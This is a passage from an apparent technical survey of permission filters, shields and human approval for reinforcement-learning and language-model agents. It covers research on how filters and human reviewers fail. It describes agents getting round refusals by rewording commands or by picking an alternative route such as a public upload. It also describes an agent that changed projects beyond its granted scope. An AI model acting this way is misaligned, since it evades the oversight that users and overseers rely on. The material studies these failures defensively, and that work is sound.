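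Suppose the pole is upright and the cart is near the right end of its track. If the agent keeps pushing right, the cart leaves the track and the episode ends with the lowest reward. This is a failure under the paper's assumption, but both rules are only about the pole, so the filter permits every push.

The agent has to learn the missing rule for itself. After enough failed episodes, it expects little reward near the end of the track and stays away. Nothing prevents it from going there, although Politowicz and colleagues count this learned avoidance as part of the protection and describe actions that the agent has generalised to be unsafe as blocked. The penalised Atari agents in the last section also learned from failures, but they kept causing catastrophes. A simulated cart can leave its track without doing any harm, but this way of learning is unsuitable where even one failure is too many,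 because the agent has to fail before it learns the rule.

A narrower guarantee does hold: no action on the list reaches the environment if the features are measured correctly and the program has no bugs. This is useful because Saunders and colleagues could not offer a comparable guarantee for examples their classifiers had never seen.

Hand-written rules can also block actions that should be allowed. The Lane Keeping rules use only the car's position. A car that has drifted to δ = −0.6 and is already heading back towards the centre at an angle may need to steer right to straighten out. The filter blocks this and steers left instead until the car has passed −0.5. The CartPole rules avoid this kind of mistake because they apply only while the pole is still falling. Adding the car's heading to the steering rules would help in the same way, but it would make the condition longer and require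 one more measurement.

This analysis applies only to deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. In other environments, the designer must also decide how likely a bad result must be before the action goes on the list.

### From efficiency to safety

The word "permissibility" comes from a paper on autonomous driving that Mazumder, Liu and others presented at a 2018 workshop. A later version, *Knowledge-Guided Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mazumder, 2022), builds knowledge about permissible actions into two deep reinforcement learning algorithms so that they stop retrying non-permissible ones, and reports markedly faster training.

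A function trained on enough of these wasted moves could judge an action before the agent takes it. Politowicz and colleagues mention this kind of supervised learning as a future way to construct shields automatically. The drawback for safety is that the agent would have to take unsafe actions to obtain the labels. This could be acceptable in a simulator, but elsewhere a person has to supply the judgements.

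### Turning a correction into a rule

Some tasks are too varied for anyone to write the rules beforehand. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, illustrate this with a language model that works as a therapist, though they do not recommend such a product. The therapist has to respect privacy, follow patients' wishes and prevent harm, and these aims conflict in ways that no list of rules written in advance would cover.

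Their design, GRACE, separates the rules from the agent. A "moral module" holds the rules and determines which types of action are permissible in the current situation. The agent chooses a specific action that serves its goal. A "guard", which is a permission filter in the sense used here, blocks the action if it doesn't belong to a permissible type. A "moral advisor", which could be one person, a committee or a body of professional norms, corrects the system when it goes wrong.

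Each correction has the form "action a was not permissible in situation s for reason P, and an action of type φ was expected". The moral module turns this into the rule P → φ. The rules follow the philosopher John Horty's logic, in which a rule applies by default but a conflicting higher-ranked rule overrides it.

The therapist begins with two rules:

- Rule 1: if data is private, protect it.
- Rule 2: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it. This outranks Rule 1.

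A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so Rule 1 applies and permits only actions that protect that location. The agent cannot get help without revealing where the patient is, so it does nothing.

The advisor sees this and replies that idling was not permissible, because harm was foreseeable, and that the agent should have reported the risk. The reason becomes the condition of a new rule and the expected action becomes its consequence:

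- Rule 3: if harm is foreseeable, report it. This outranks Rule 1.

If another patient sends a similar message, Rules 1 and 3 both apply, but Rule 3 overrides Rule 1, so the agent may reveal the location to an emergency service. If the agent proposes to call a number, the guard can check whether the number belongs to an emergency service and refuse the call if it does not.

The correction covers more than the case that prompted it. The rule does not mention the park, so it also applies to a patient at home or on a bridge. The Pong classifier needed 120 examples of a forbidden action to learn a simple boundary, because a bare "no" does not show which feature of the situation mattered. A reason identifies that feature immediately, but a badly chosen reason causes errors in many situations. Jahn and colleagues accept that the quality of the rules depends on the quality of the feedback.

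The same patient could also have written "please do not intervene". Rule 2 then calls for respecting the wish, Rule 3 calls for reporting, and neither rule outranks the other. GRACE treats both as permissible and leaves the choice to the agent, which may estimate how serious the risk is. Jahn and colleagues consider this a sensible use of the agent's abilities. But the filter exists because the agent's own objective is incomplete. Until the advisor corrects this case too, the filter will permit the agent not to intervene when a patient is suicidal.

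Fixed rankings can also fail when priorities depend on the situation. Knoks and Slavkovik's *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* examines systems that put all their values in one fixed order. It discusses a person who can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. The child matters more here, but in other situations the promise may outweigh a concern for someone's welfare. GRACE is more flexible because it can leave rules unranked, but any ranking it does contain applies in every case. As written, Rule 3 would justify revealing a patient's location to prevent a trivial foreseeable harm. The advisor could add a narrower rule about trivial harms, but probably after the agent had already revealed somebody's location for no good reason.

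### What the first implementations showed

Jahn and colleagues say that two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, demonstrate feasibility, but they give no measurements. A full version is in development, and they plan to test how much the rules reduce performance, how reliably the agent follows them, and how well the system uses advice from real human overseers.

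*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes the approach in reinforcement learning in more detail. A simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It can push people off the bridge by colliding with them, and people who fall into the water drown unless the robot rescues them. At first the robot has no rule about rescuing people, so it continues its delivery. A "moral judge" tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. Further corrections can teach it which duty comes first when it can't reach someone in the water without pushing someone else in.

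In the first tests, the robot learned to derive its duties from such feedback and then acted on them. Dargasz calls the results promising but reports limitations in both the design and the program. The most important qualification is that the judge was itself a rule-based program, so the experiments show that the robot can recover rules from a teacher that already has them and applies them without mistakes. The tests did not include the inconsistency of human judges, who forget reasons, give different ones on different days and disagree with each other.

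The bridge example also illustrates that a permission filter can enforce prohibitions better than duties. To stop the robot from pushing people off the bridge, a filter only has to refuse certain moves, and Dargasz suggests shielding for this. Rescuing someone is a skill, so the robot needs training for it. A filter could refuse every step that takes the robot away from a drowning person, but this would not teach it to pull anyone out. The therapist's failure was also an omission, so a filter that always permits doing nothing would not have caught it.

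### The verdict on an action that no rule mentions

Whether the rules are written by hand or learned, the designer has to decide if the filter should permit or refuse actions that no rule covers. The filter permits them in the permissibility framework and refuses them when it uses a whitelist.

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued for whitelists of effects rather than actions. He considers a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room, and knocks over a vase in its way. Nobody can list all the damage a robot might do, so he suggests listing the acceptable changes and penalising every other one. The agent keeps a probability for what each object is, and when its action shifts these probabilities in a way that is not on the list, it loses reward in proportion to the shift. Permission for a change does not cover its reverse, so an agent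 allowed to mend a vase is still penalised for breaking one. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds with moderate sensor noise, an agent with a whitelist reached every goal without side effects, while an ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases.

This is a penalty, so a large enough reward could still make breaking the vase worthwhile. A permission filter would apply the same idea to actions and refuse any pair (s, a) that matches no entry on the list. Filtering actions also avoids a problem that TurnTrout calls clinginess. An agent that loses reward whenever an unlisted change occurs has a reason to stop other people from causing such changes. A filter gives it no such reason, because it checks only the actions the agent proposes.

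A whitelist is attractive mainly because its gaps are safer. As TurnTrout puts it, an incomplete one "means missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". This is broadly right for a robot that can stand still, but it requires that refusing is harmless, which was not true for the therapist, and that the entries distinguish the cases that matter. TurnTrout concedes that his agent would receive no penalty for passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, because it would still be a hard drive afterwards. Similarly, a whitelist that includes "send an email" permits an email containing the company's passwords.

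A rough calculation shows whether a filter should permit or refuse unlisted actions by default. Let u be the share of unlisted actions that the responsible person would forbid, P the loss from a false permit and R the loss from a false refusal. The average loss per unlisted action is uP if the filter permits them all and (1 − u)R if it refuses them all. Refusal is the better default if u is greater than R / (P + R).

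For the child's film account, suppose the parent considers showing one unsuitable film as bad as hiding 50 good ones. Then P = 50, R = 1, and the break-even point is 1/51, or about 2%. If 5% of new films are unsuitable, the expected loss per film is 2.5 for permitting them and 0.95 for refusing them, so the filter should hide new films until someone has approved them. If only 1% are unsuitable, the losses are 0.5 and 0.99, and the filter should show them. The parent has to guess u, because it is a rate among films nobody has judged. It also depends on the agent's preferences. If a recommender favours violent films, the share of forbidden films will be higher among its unlisted proposals than in the catalogue.

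Asking a person is often better than either. If a question bothers the parent at most a fifth as much as a missed film, asking is the best choice at both rates, provided that the parent answers carefully. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes a version of this the default for assistants that act on a user's behalf. An agent may stay silent, ask, offer something the user can reject, or act. While it does not know whether it is authorized, it may ask for permission but may not act on the outside world. The framework also separates permission from the agent's estimate of what the user wants, so new observations can make the agent more confident that the user would agree, but they do not authorize it to act.

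TurnTrout likewise suggests that an agent could ask to extend its whitelist when one missing entry blocks many otherwise good plans. He adds that the agent should be indifferent to the answer, because an agent that gains from approval has a motive to manipulate the person who gives it.

### Choosing between rules and a classifier

Rules are easier to inspect than a network's weights. A reader can notice the apparent sign problem in the CartPole formula without running the program, whereas a similar error in the weights would show up only in the network's behaviour. But a rule is only as readable as its terms. "If harm is foreseeable, report it" is clear English, but a program still has to decide whether a patient's message makes harm foreseeable. For free text, that program will probably be a learned classifier, and Jahn and colleagues allow for neural components that interpret what the guard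 observes. Even in FlappyBird, where the agent learned from the pixels on the screen, the rules used numerical positions for the bird and the pipes.

Where such numbers are available, rules can save a lot of work. The Pong classifier took more than four hours of human oversight to learn what amounts to a limit on the paddle's vertical position. With access to that position, a programmer could have written the limit in one line of code. A programmer could not do the same for "too frightening for a seven-year-old", although a parent can easily give examples.

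Rules can also cover situations that are missing from the training data. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) tests this with simulated traffic at a crosswalk. A classifier trained on demonstrations of permitted driving never flagged a car that entered on a green light while a pedestrian was still crossing. The demonstrations contained no such situation, and the green light mattered most in all of them. A written rule against moves that lead to a conflict catches this case without any examples.

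The same experiment shows that the way the rule is combined with the learned part matters. When the rule forbids entering the crosswalk, only waiting is left. A network that must also satisfy the principle that some move is always permitted can infer that waiting is allowed, again without an example. A filter added after an ordinary classifier removes the forbidden move but does not make the classifier label the remaining one as permitted, so the car could be left with no permitted move. Adding the principle to the training objective is not enough either. In three of five runs, this made the network permit the forbidden move again, because training mostly strengthened the move the network already favoured.

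Explicit rules make it easier to find out why a forbidden action got through. When the advisor corrects an action in GRACE, the moral module checks whether it had permitted that type of action. If it had, the rules need to change. If it had not, the agent chose an impermissible action and the guard failed to stop it, so the rules can stay as they are. A wrong score from a classifier doesn't show what caused the error. Saunders and colleagues had to watch videos to find out how their Road Runner agent was dying.

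Editing a rule is quick, but interactions between rules get harder to manage as the list grows. A list of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 rules. Most pairs never conflict, but someone has to find those that do. Even the therapist's three rules included a pair that nobody had ranked, and one more sentence from the patient brought that pair into conflict.

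## How reliable people's permission decisions are

If people approve actions they would reject on reflection, a filter that learns from their verdicts or corrections will approve those actions too. Assistants built on language models now ask their users for permission many times a day, and researchers have begun to measure how people answer.

### Three ways to supervise the same day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The script contained 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to wrapping up trip plans. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant booked a $35 ride to the airport, as requested, but it also proposed to buy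 a $25 lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

Each participant worked under one of three arrangements. The 34 people in the per-action group approved or denied every action. The 44 people in the automated-review group decided only on the ten actions that a language model had not cleared in advance, including all seven overreaching ones. The 35 people in the standing-rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. The software then applied their choices for the rest of the day. Five actions that fit none of the four kinds ran automatically.

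| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions that went ahead | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |
| Of these, explicitly approved by the participant | 96 | 142 | 133 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment for the action and its order, their rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than the per-action group's (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the automated-review group's, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so the better-protected participants were not refusing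 everything.

The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The rules blocked only 31 of the 245 overreaching actions and allowed 15. The other 199 went back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. The rules about private information are the clearest example. Every action of this kind in the script was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing else. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", perhaps sensibly, since they did not know which actions would come up, and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages.

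The standing-rules group approved each of the seven actions at a higher rate than the other groups did, which is harder to explain. Only people who had chosen "ask" saw the question, so selection could explain part of the gap. It cannot explain all of it, because the 60.4% in the table covers all 35 participants, including those whose rules blocked the action. People who have written rules may feel that they have already taken precautions, but Yan did not collect their reasons. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the gap between this group and the per-action approval group was slightly larger in the original randomised sample, at 25.0 points.

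Not all of these approvals were mistakes. An action counts as overreach if the task did not call for it, but some users would welcome an offer of travel insurance for $12. No real money or messages were at stake, either. Comparing the approvals with participants' earlier answers gives better evidence of unreliability. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should act, ask or never act in eight short examples. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to an example was later asked about the matching action, and in 24 of these they approved it. Some may have reconsidered once they saw the details, but a filter trained on the earlier answers would refuse these actions, while one trained on the later answers would permit them.

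### What the "ask" verdict is worth

When a filter returns "ask", its protection depends entirely on the answer. Let m be the share of forbidden actions that the person approves when asked, and k the cost of one interruption. As before, u is the share of unlisted actions that are forbidden and P the loss from a false permit. If the person never refuses an acceptable action, the average loss from asking is

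umP + k.

In the example of the child's film account, P was 50, u was 5% and each question added a loss of at most 0.2. If the parent always answers correctly, asking loses at most 0.2 per film, compared with 0.95 for hiding every new film. If the parent instead approves 40.3% of the unsuitable films, the rate at which Yan's per-action group approved overreach, the loss from asking rises to 0.05 × 0.403 × 50 + 0.2, or about 1.21, and the filter would do better to hide all new films without asking. The two losses are equal when m, the share of unsuitable films the parent approves, is 30%. A rate from one task does not transfer directly to another, but asking is not a safe default until somebody has measured m.

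Software can also be confidently wrong, so asking the user only when it is unsure misses some errors. Yan also built a program that reads the description of a software tool and works out which of the user's rules apply to it. In a simulation with "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category. Referring its low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the program was confident in most of its errors. The referrals also raised the share of needless interruptions or blocks from 4% to 7%.

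Yan recommends that an interface show people which actions they will be asked about before they choose "ask". It could also suggest narrower rules. For example, after someone approves several messages to the same person, it might offer a rule that allows messages to that person but requires approval for messages to anyone else.

### Predicting one person's answers from other people's

If people will not commit to rules, software can try to infer what they would allow from their past decisions. Wu and colleagues built their predictor of data-sharing permissions on a survey in which participants imagined training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions, such as whether a tax tool may have their social security number to retrieve last year's filing. Five of the questions included data that the task did not need. The possible answers were to share always, to share this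 time but ask again, to withhold this time but ask again, and never to share.

On average, people chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%. For the remaining 55.5%, they wanted the assistant to ask again, much as most of Yan's participants did.

People were more consistent in some areas of life than in others. About 85% of participants gave the same share-or-withhold answer to every request about entertainment, and a similar proportion did so for smart-home devices, but only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel. People who answer consistently can still share too much. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. They also shared about 38% of the data they correctly recognised as unnecessary. Wu and colleagues opened the survey with questions about privacy to make people more careful, so people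 may share even more in everyday life.

The predictor uses collaborative filtering, which film services use to guess what a viewer will like from the ratings of viewers with similar taste. The data form a table with a row for each person and a column for each request, meaning a type of data in a particular context. A filled cell records whether the person shared the data, and the method predicts the empty ones. It represents every person and every request by a list of numbers, then repeatedly averages each person's list with those of the requests they answered, and each request's list with those of the people who answered it. To score a new pair of person and request, it multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A threshold turns the score into "permit" or "refuse".

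In this design, a recommendation method learns the permission function and so determines which actions are allowed. Elsewhere, the recommender is the agent whose proposals need checking. The function now depends on the user as well as on the situation and the action.

Collaborative filtering cannot predict decisions about a type of data that nobody has been asked about, so Wu and colleagues combined it with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The model receives the user's earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy. It also receives the high-confidence collaborative-filtering predictions, which cover about 35% of requests. Including the less certain predictions made the results worse. The model returns a predicted decision and a confidence score.

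The combined model's accuracy of 85.1% is only slightly better than that of collaborative filtering alone (83.3%) or of the language model with only the user's own history (84.4%). It still granted 15.2% of the requests that the user would have refused. Of the 7,563 decisions in the data, 5,244 were permissions, so a program that shared everything would be right 69.3% of the time. That is more accurate than the language model without any of the user's history (66.9%), but the program would also grant every request that the user would have refused.

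The test was also easier than real use, because Wu and colleagues used only "always" and "never" as correct answers and left out every answer that included "ask me next time". The test therefore measured how well the model predicts what people want when they have made up their minds. Its accuracy on the other half of the requests is unknown.

If the model acts only on its confident predictions, which are right 94.4% of the time, it decides just 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of those wrong, and send 741 to the user. False permits become rarer, but users again have to answer most requests, and they may get some wrong.

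Accuracy also varied widely between users. Predictions averaged 97.6% accuracy for the fifth of users with the best results and 69.7% for the fifth with the worst. For one user, who shared freely in some areas and withheld data in others, only 49.0% of predictions were correct. The language model tended to follow the collaborative-filtering predictions even when they were wrong. The system is therefore likely to apply other people's permissions to a person with unusual views on privacy until it has enough of that person's own decisions.

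### What people look at before they approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked experienced users how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on the user's machine, and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look at only one part of the request, with 31.8% checking which file it names and 25.2% focusing on the command or the title. Because these figures are self-reported, they probably overstate how carefully people check requests.

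People focus on requests that look dangerous. About three quarters check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but harmful actions that look routine will get little scrutiny. This pattern also suggests that verdicts on obviously dangerous actions make better training labels than verdicts on ordinary ones.

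Many practitioners also misjudge how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73.0% said that they fully understood what their agents do, but when interviewees had to explain it in their own words, almost half described partial understanding or none. One interviewee approved an action and saw the agent do something other than what they expected. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. A classifier trained on that approval would learn to allow changes across the workspace, even though the user only meant to allow changes to one project.

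A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One practitioner refused several requests while an agent was fixing a fault. The agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it respected the refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object only to opening that file, or to any approach that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let users say which they mean. The corrections in GRACE would help here too, because they come with reasons.

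People's decisions also depend on what the prompt shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows an auditor to see only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor.

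Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the action. They approved 43.3% when the prompt also gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. Approval fell to 24.2% when the screen arranged the same facts to show the combined effect of those steps, but this last improvement is uncertain because its 95% interval includes zero. From the least to the most informative screen, the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

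The same kinds of action thus received different labels depending on what the screen showed. If a labeller did not see that the attachment contained raw rows, the stored "permit" is wrong, and giving the classifier more information than the labeller had will not correct the label. Current products mostly collect the less informed labels. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line.

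### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission requests closely after approving many of them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Time pressure has a similar effect. One interviewee, with three hours left to deliver some work, said they would not read anything.

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not by itself prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless. A proper test needs commands that are known to be dangerous, and Anthropic apparently ran one. According to a second-hand account by the website Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the rate fell from about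 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for an automated classifier that caught 89% of the same commands, so these numbers warrant some caution. If they are right, fatigue is only part of the problem. Even rested testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would not have made them reliable.

Many users get so many permission prompts that they turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) observes that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompts, an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

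People who switch off permission prompts do not always stop supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. Interruptions are probably more trustworthy labels than approvals, because interrupting takes more effort than the single click needed to approve.

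Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what fatigue does to a filter that asks. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th request, catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45, and catches only 20% from 65 onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. When the filter referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred only the 64% with the highest risk scores, 42% did. The result follows from the assumed curve, as Turan says, and nobody has yet fitted the curve to real reviewers.

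Fatigue is especially harmful to training labels because its errors do not cancel out. A tired person mostly permits actions that should be blocked, often in long runs late in a session. The Atari experiments were vulnerable to these errors because every missed block became a "permit" label. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, and tracking whether the user disagrees with the agent less often over time. A labelling team could use the same checks and discard a person's labels from the point where they start to miss planted cases.

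Salerno and colleagues add that repeated clicks on "allow" should not count as evidence of a lasting preference. This complicates Yan's idea of turning repeated approvals into a rule. Yan would ask the user to confirm the rule, but that gives an already tired user another prompt.

### Disagreement and whose permission counts

People agree much more about what an action does than about whether to allow it. Three annotators in Yan's study labelled 120 software tools by the data they handle and by whether they affect anyone besides the user. Their agreement was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.52 when Turan had three language models judge how risky 125 coding actions were. Turan built in some of the disagreement by having the models play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic one called 87 actions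 safe and the cautious one 45.

People in the survey by Wu and colleagues disagreed much more about sharing their account credentials than about sharing their music listening history. If sharing counts as 1 and withholding as 0, the standard deviation of their answers is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion who agree to share. It is largest, at 0.5, when people split evenly. It was 0.498 for credentials, which corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45, and 0.125 for music history, or about 98 to 2. A single permission function for everyone could therefore satisfy nearly all users about their music, but it would be wrong for about 45% of them about their credentials, however much data it learned from.

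Taking a majority vote does not solve the problem if the procedure shifts people's answers. Suppose a developer trained a filter on the majority verdict for each of Yan's seven overreaching actions. With the per-action group's answers, the filter would refuse six and permit only a phone call to the airport. With the answers the standing-rules group gave when asked, it would permit six and refuse only a public post about the user's travels. Both groups judged the same actions with the same descriptions.

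The developer also has to decide whose judgements to include in the data. For a personal assistant, the natural choice is the user, and for a child's film account, it is the parent. At work, the person who clicks "allow" may have no authority over the company's data. Some approvals also affect people who never see the prompt. For example, a user who lets an assistant read their private messages also exposes what their friends wrote.

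Pooling everyone's answers still involves deciding how much each person's judgement counts. People who approve by default get through more requests per hour than people who read each one, so they contribute more labels. Giving each person equal weight, instead of each label, removes that advantage. If careful labellers are in the minority, giving more weight to people who agree with the rest would restore it.

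## What is executed after a refusal

A refusal determines what will not happen, but something still has to happen next. A game needs a move for the next frame, and a car keeps rolling while the filter decides. A filter therefore needs a second function besides f. If g(s, a) is the fallback action, which takes the place of a refused one, then

executed action = a if f(s, a) = 1, and g(s, a) if f(s, a) = 0.

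The simplest g is a single fixed action. The most demanding versions need a second trained policy or a person who is available to answer.

### A fixed replacement

The designer can choose one safe action in advance for the filter to execute after every refusal. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues replaced every refused action with "up", which moved the paddle away from the forbidden strip. A lookup table is more flexible because the replacement can depend on the situation or on the refused action. In Space Invaders, the filter removed "fire" from the refused action, so the agent still moved left or right as it had chosen but did not shoot its barriers.

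A fixed replacement action can itself be unsafe. If the Pong screen had a second forbidden strip at the top, for example, "up" would sometimes cause the catastrophe. Applying f to the replacement as well would catch some of these cases. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built also uses an arbitrary fixed action, but only one that is safe under its model of the environment.

The classifier could also learn which replacement the human overseer would have chosen. Saunders and colleagues left this out because it would have made the learning problem harder and seemed unlikely to change their conclusions.

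### Another choice by the agent

The filter can also return the decision to the agent. In Road Runner, the agent received its usual penalty and had to choose again. The grid-world agents of Abel and colleagues likewise stayed in the same state and received a large negative reward. The designer doesn't need to know any safe action, but the environment has to pause while the agent chooses again, which is possible in a game emulator but not on a road. The agent also has to vary its choices. The penalty may lead a learning agent to do so, but a fixed policy that always picks the same action in the same situation will keep proposing the refused one.

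Each new attempt is another chance for a false permit. Suppose the filter wrongly permits 2% of forbidden actions, and the agent tries ten different forbidden actions. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A language model that can reword a refused command can make many such attempts.

If the agent gives the filter a ranked list of actions, as Alshiekh and colleagues suggest, the filter can choose the first permitted one without going back to the agent. Some learning algorithms produce such a ranking anyway. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of every action in every situation, so a program can choose the permitted action with the highest estimate.

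The agent's next-ranked action is often another way to achieve the same result. If the filter stops an assistant from emailing a customer list to an outside address, the assistant's second choice may be to upload the list to a public folder. The list is then protected only if the filter also refuses the upload.

### The nearest permitted action

Robots often choose from a continuous range of speeds or forces, where a ranking of every option is impossible. The filter can instead execute the permitted action closest to the proposed one, a method that *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls action projection:

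g(s, a) = the b that minimises ‖b − a‖² subject to f(s, b) = 1.

Here each action is a list of numbers, and ‖b − a‖ is the distance between actions a and b. If a robot proposes to move forward at 1.4 metres per second and sideways at 0.3, and the only limit is 1.0 on forward speed, the projection is 1.0 forward and 0.3 sideways. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Dalal and others (2018) with a safety layer that projects actions this way to respect limits such as those on a robot's torque.

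Projection needs a measure of distance under which nearby actions have similar effects. With a $1,000 limit on payments, the nearest permitted action to a refused $5,000 payment is one of $1,000, which may be useless. Projection also needs a way to search for the boundary between permitted and refused actions. A verdict of 0 or 1 doesn't show which way to search, so a program using a learned classifier would have to use the classifier's score.

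Even where projection is easy to compute, a small correction can leave the agent close to danger. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* by keeping the permission rule fixed and changing only the fallback. In their simulation, a robot arm carries an object past a battery. The object represents a conductor that could short-circuit the battery if it came close to both terminals at once. "Holding" cancels the arm's movement, "retreat" moves the object away from the terminals, and "sampled search" tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the refused action. The table gives the results for a rule that forbids bringing the object within 20 mm of both terminals.

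| Fallback | Episodes with the task completed | Episodes within 20 mm of both terminals | Steps refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

When the robot held still after a refusal, it completed about a third as many tasks as when it retreated, and it was no safer. The filter also refused ten times as many steps, probably because the arm stayed where it was and the policy kept outputting the same movement. Projection and sampled search led to far more hazardous episodes than retreat, without a statistically significant increase in completed tasks. Cao and colleagues explain that a minimal correction keeps the object near the edge of the forbidden region, where repeated movement raises the risk. In 9.0% of its interventions,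 the projection program found no valid correction, so the robot held still.

This hazard depends on distance, so a fallback that increases distance has an advantage. The simulator also gave the filter exact positions. With a learned classifier, projection could do worse, because it puts the executed action at the threshold, where a small error in the score can change whether the action is classified as allowed.

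### A separate recovery policy

A recovery policy is a second controller that brings the agent back to safety. It takes the situation as input, returns an action, and may stay in control for many steps.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simple linear controller and a region of states in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. The agent's action goes ahead if the controller could afterwards, with high probability, return the system to this region within N steps without breaking a safety limit. Otherwise the controller takes over. In CartPole, the agent may let the pole lean as long as the controller can still straighten it.

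In this design, the filter's decision depends on the fallback controller, so a more capable controller lets the filter refuse fewer actions. However, the designer has to supply the controller and its safe region beforehand. This is practical for balancing a pole on a cart, but it is hard to say what the controller or the safe region would be for an assistant that manages someone's email.

*Look Before You Leap* (2021) uses a planner instead of a ready-made controller. The planner tries out candidate actions in a learned model of the environment and scores them by predicted reward, the catastrophe probability from a Blocker, and distance from known unsafe cases. In one test, the agent started from ten points around a catastrophe and headed for it at full speed. The method intercepted the agent more successfully than two standard planning techniques did. However, such a planner can choose bad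 actions where its learned model is wrong.

### Teaching a language-model guard to recover

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025, final version 2026), Pandya, Bland and colleagues brought recovery policies to agents built on language models. They object that existing guards for such agents only detect and block, even though an agent can cause a crash by refusing to steer a car away from an obstacle. Their guard, ReGuard, uses one learned function both to judge an action and to find a replacement.

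The designer first defines a safety margin, which is negative when the agent has failed. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The guard then estimates

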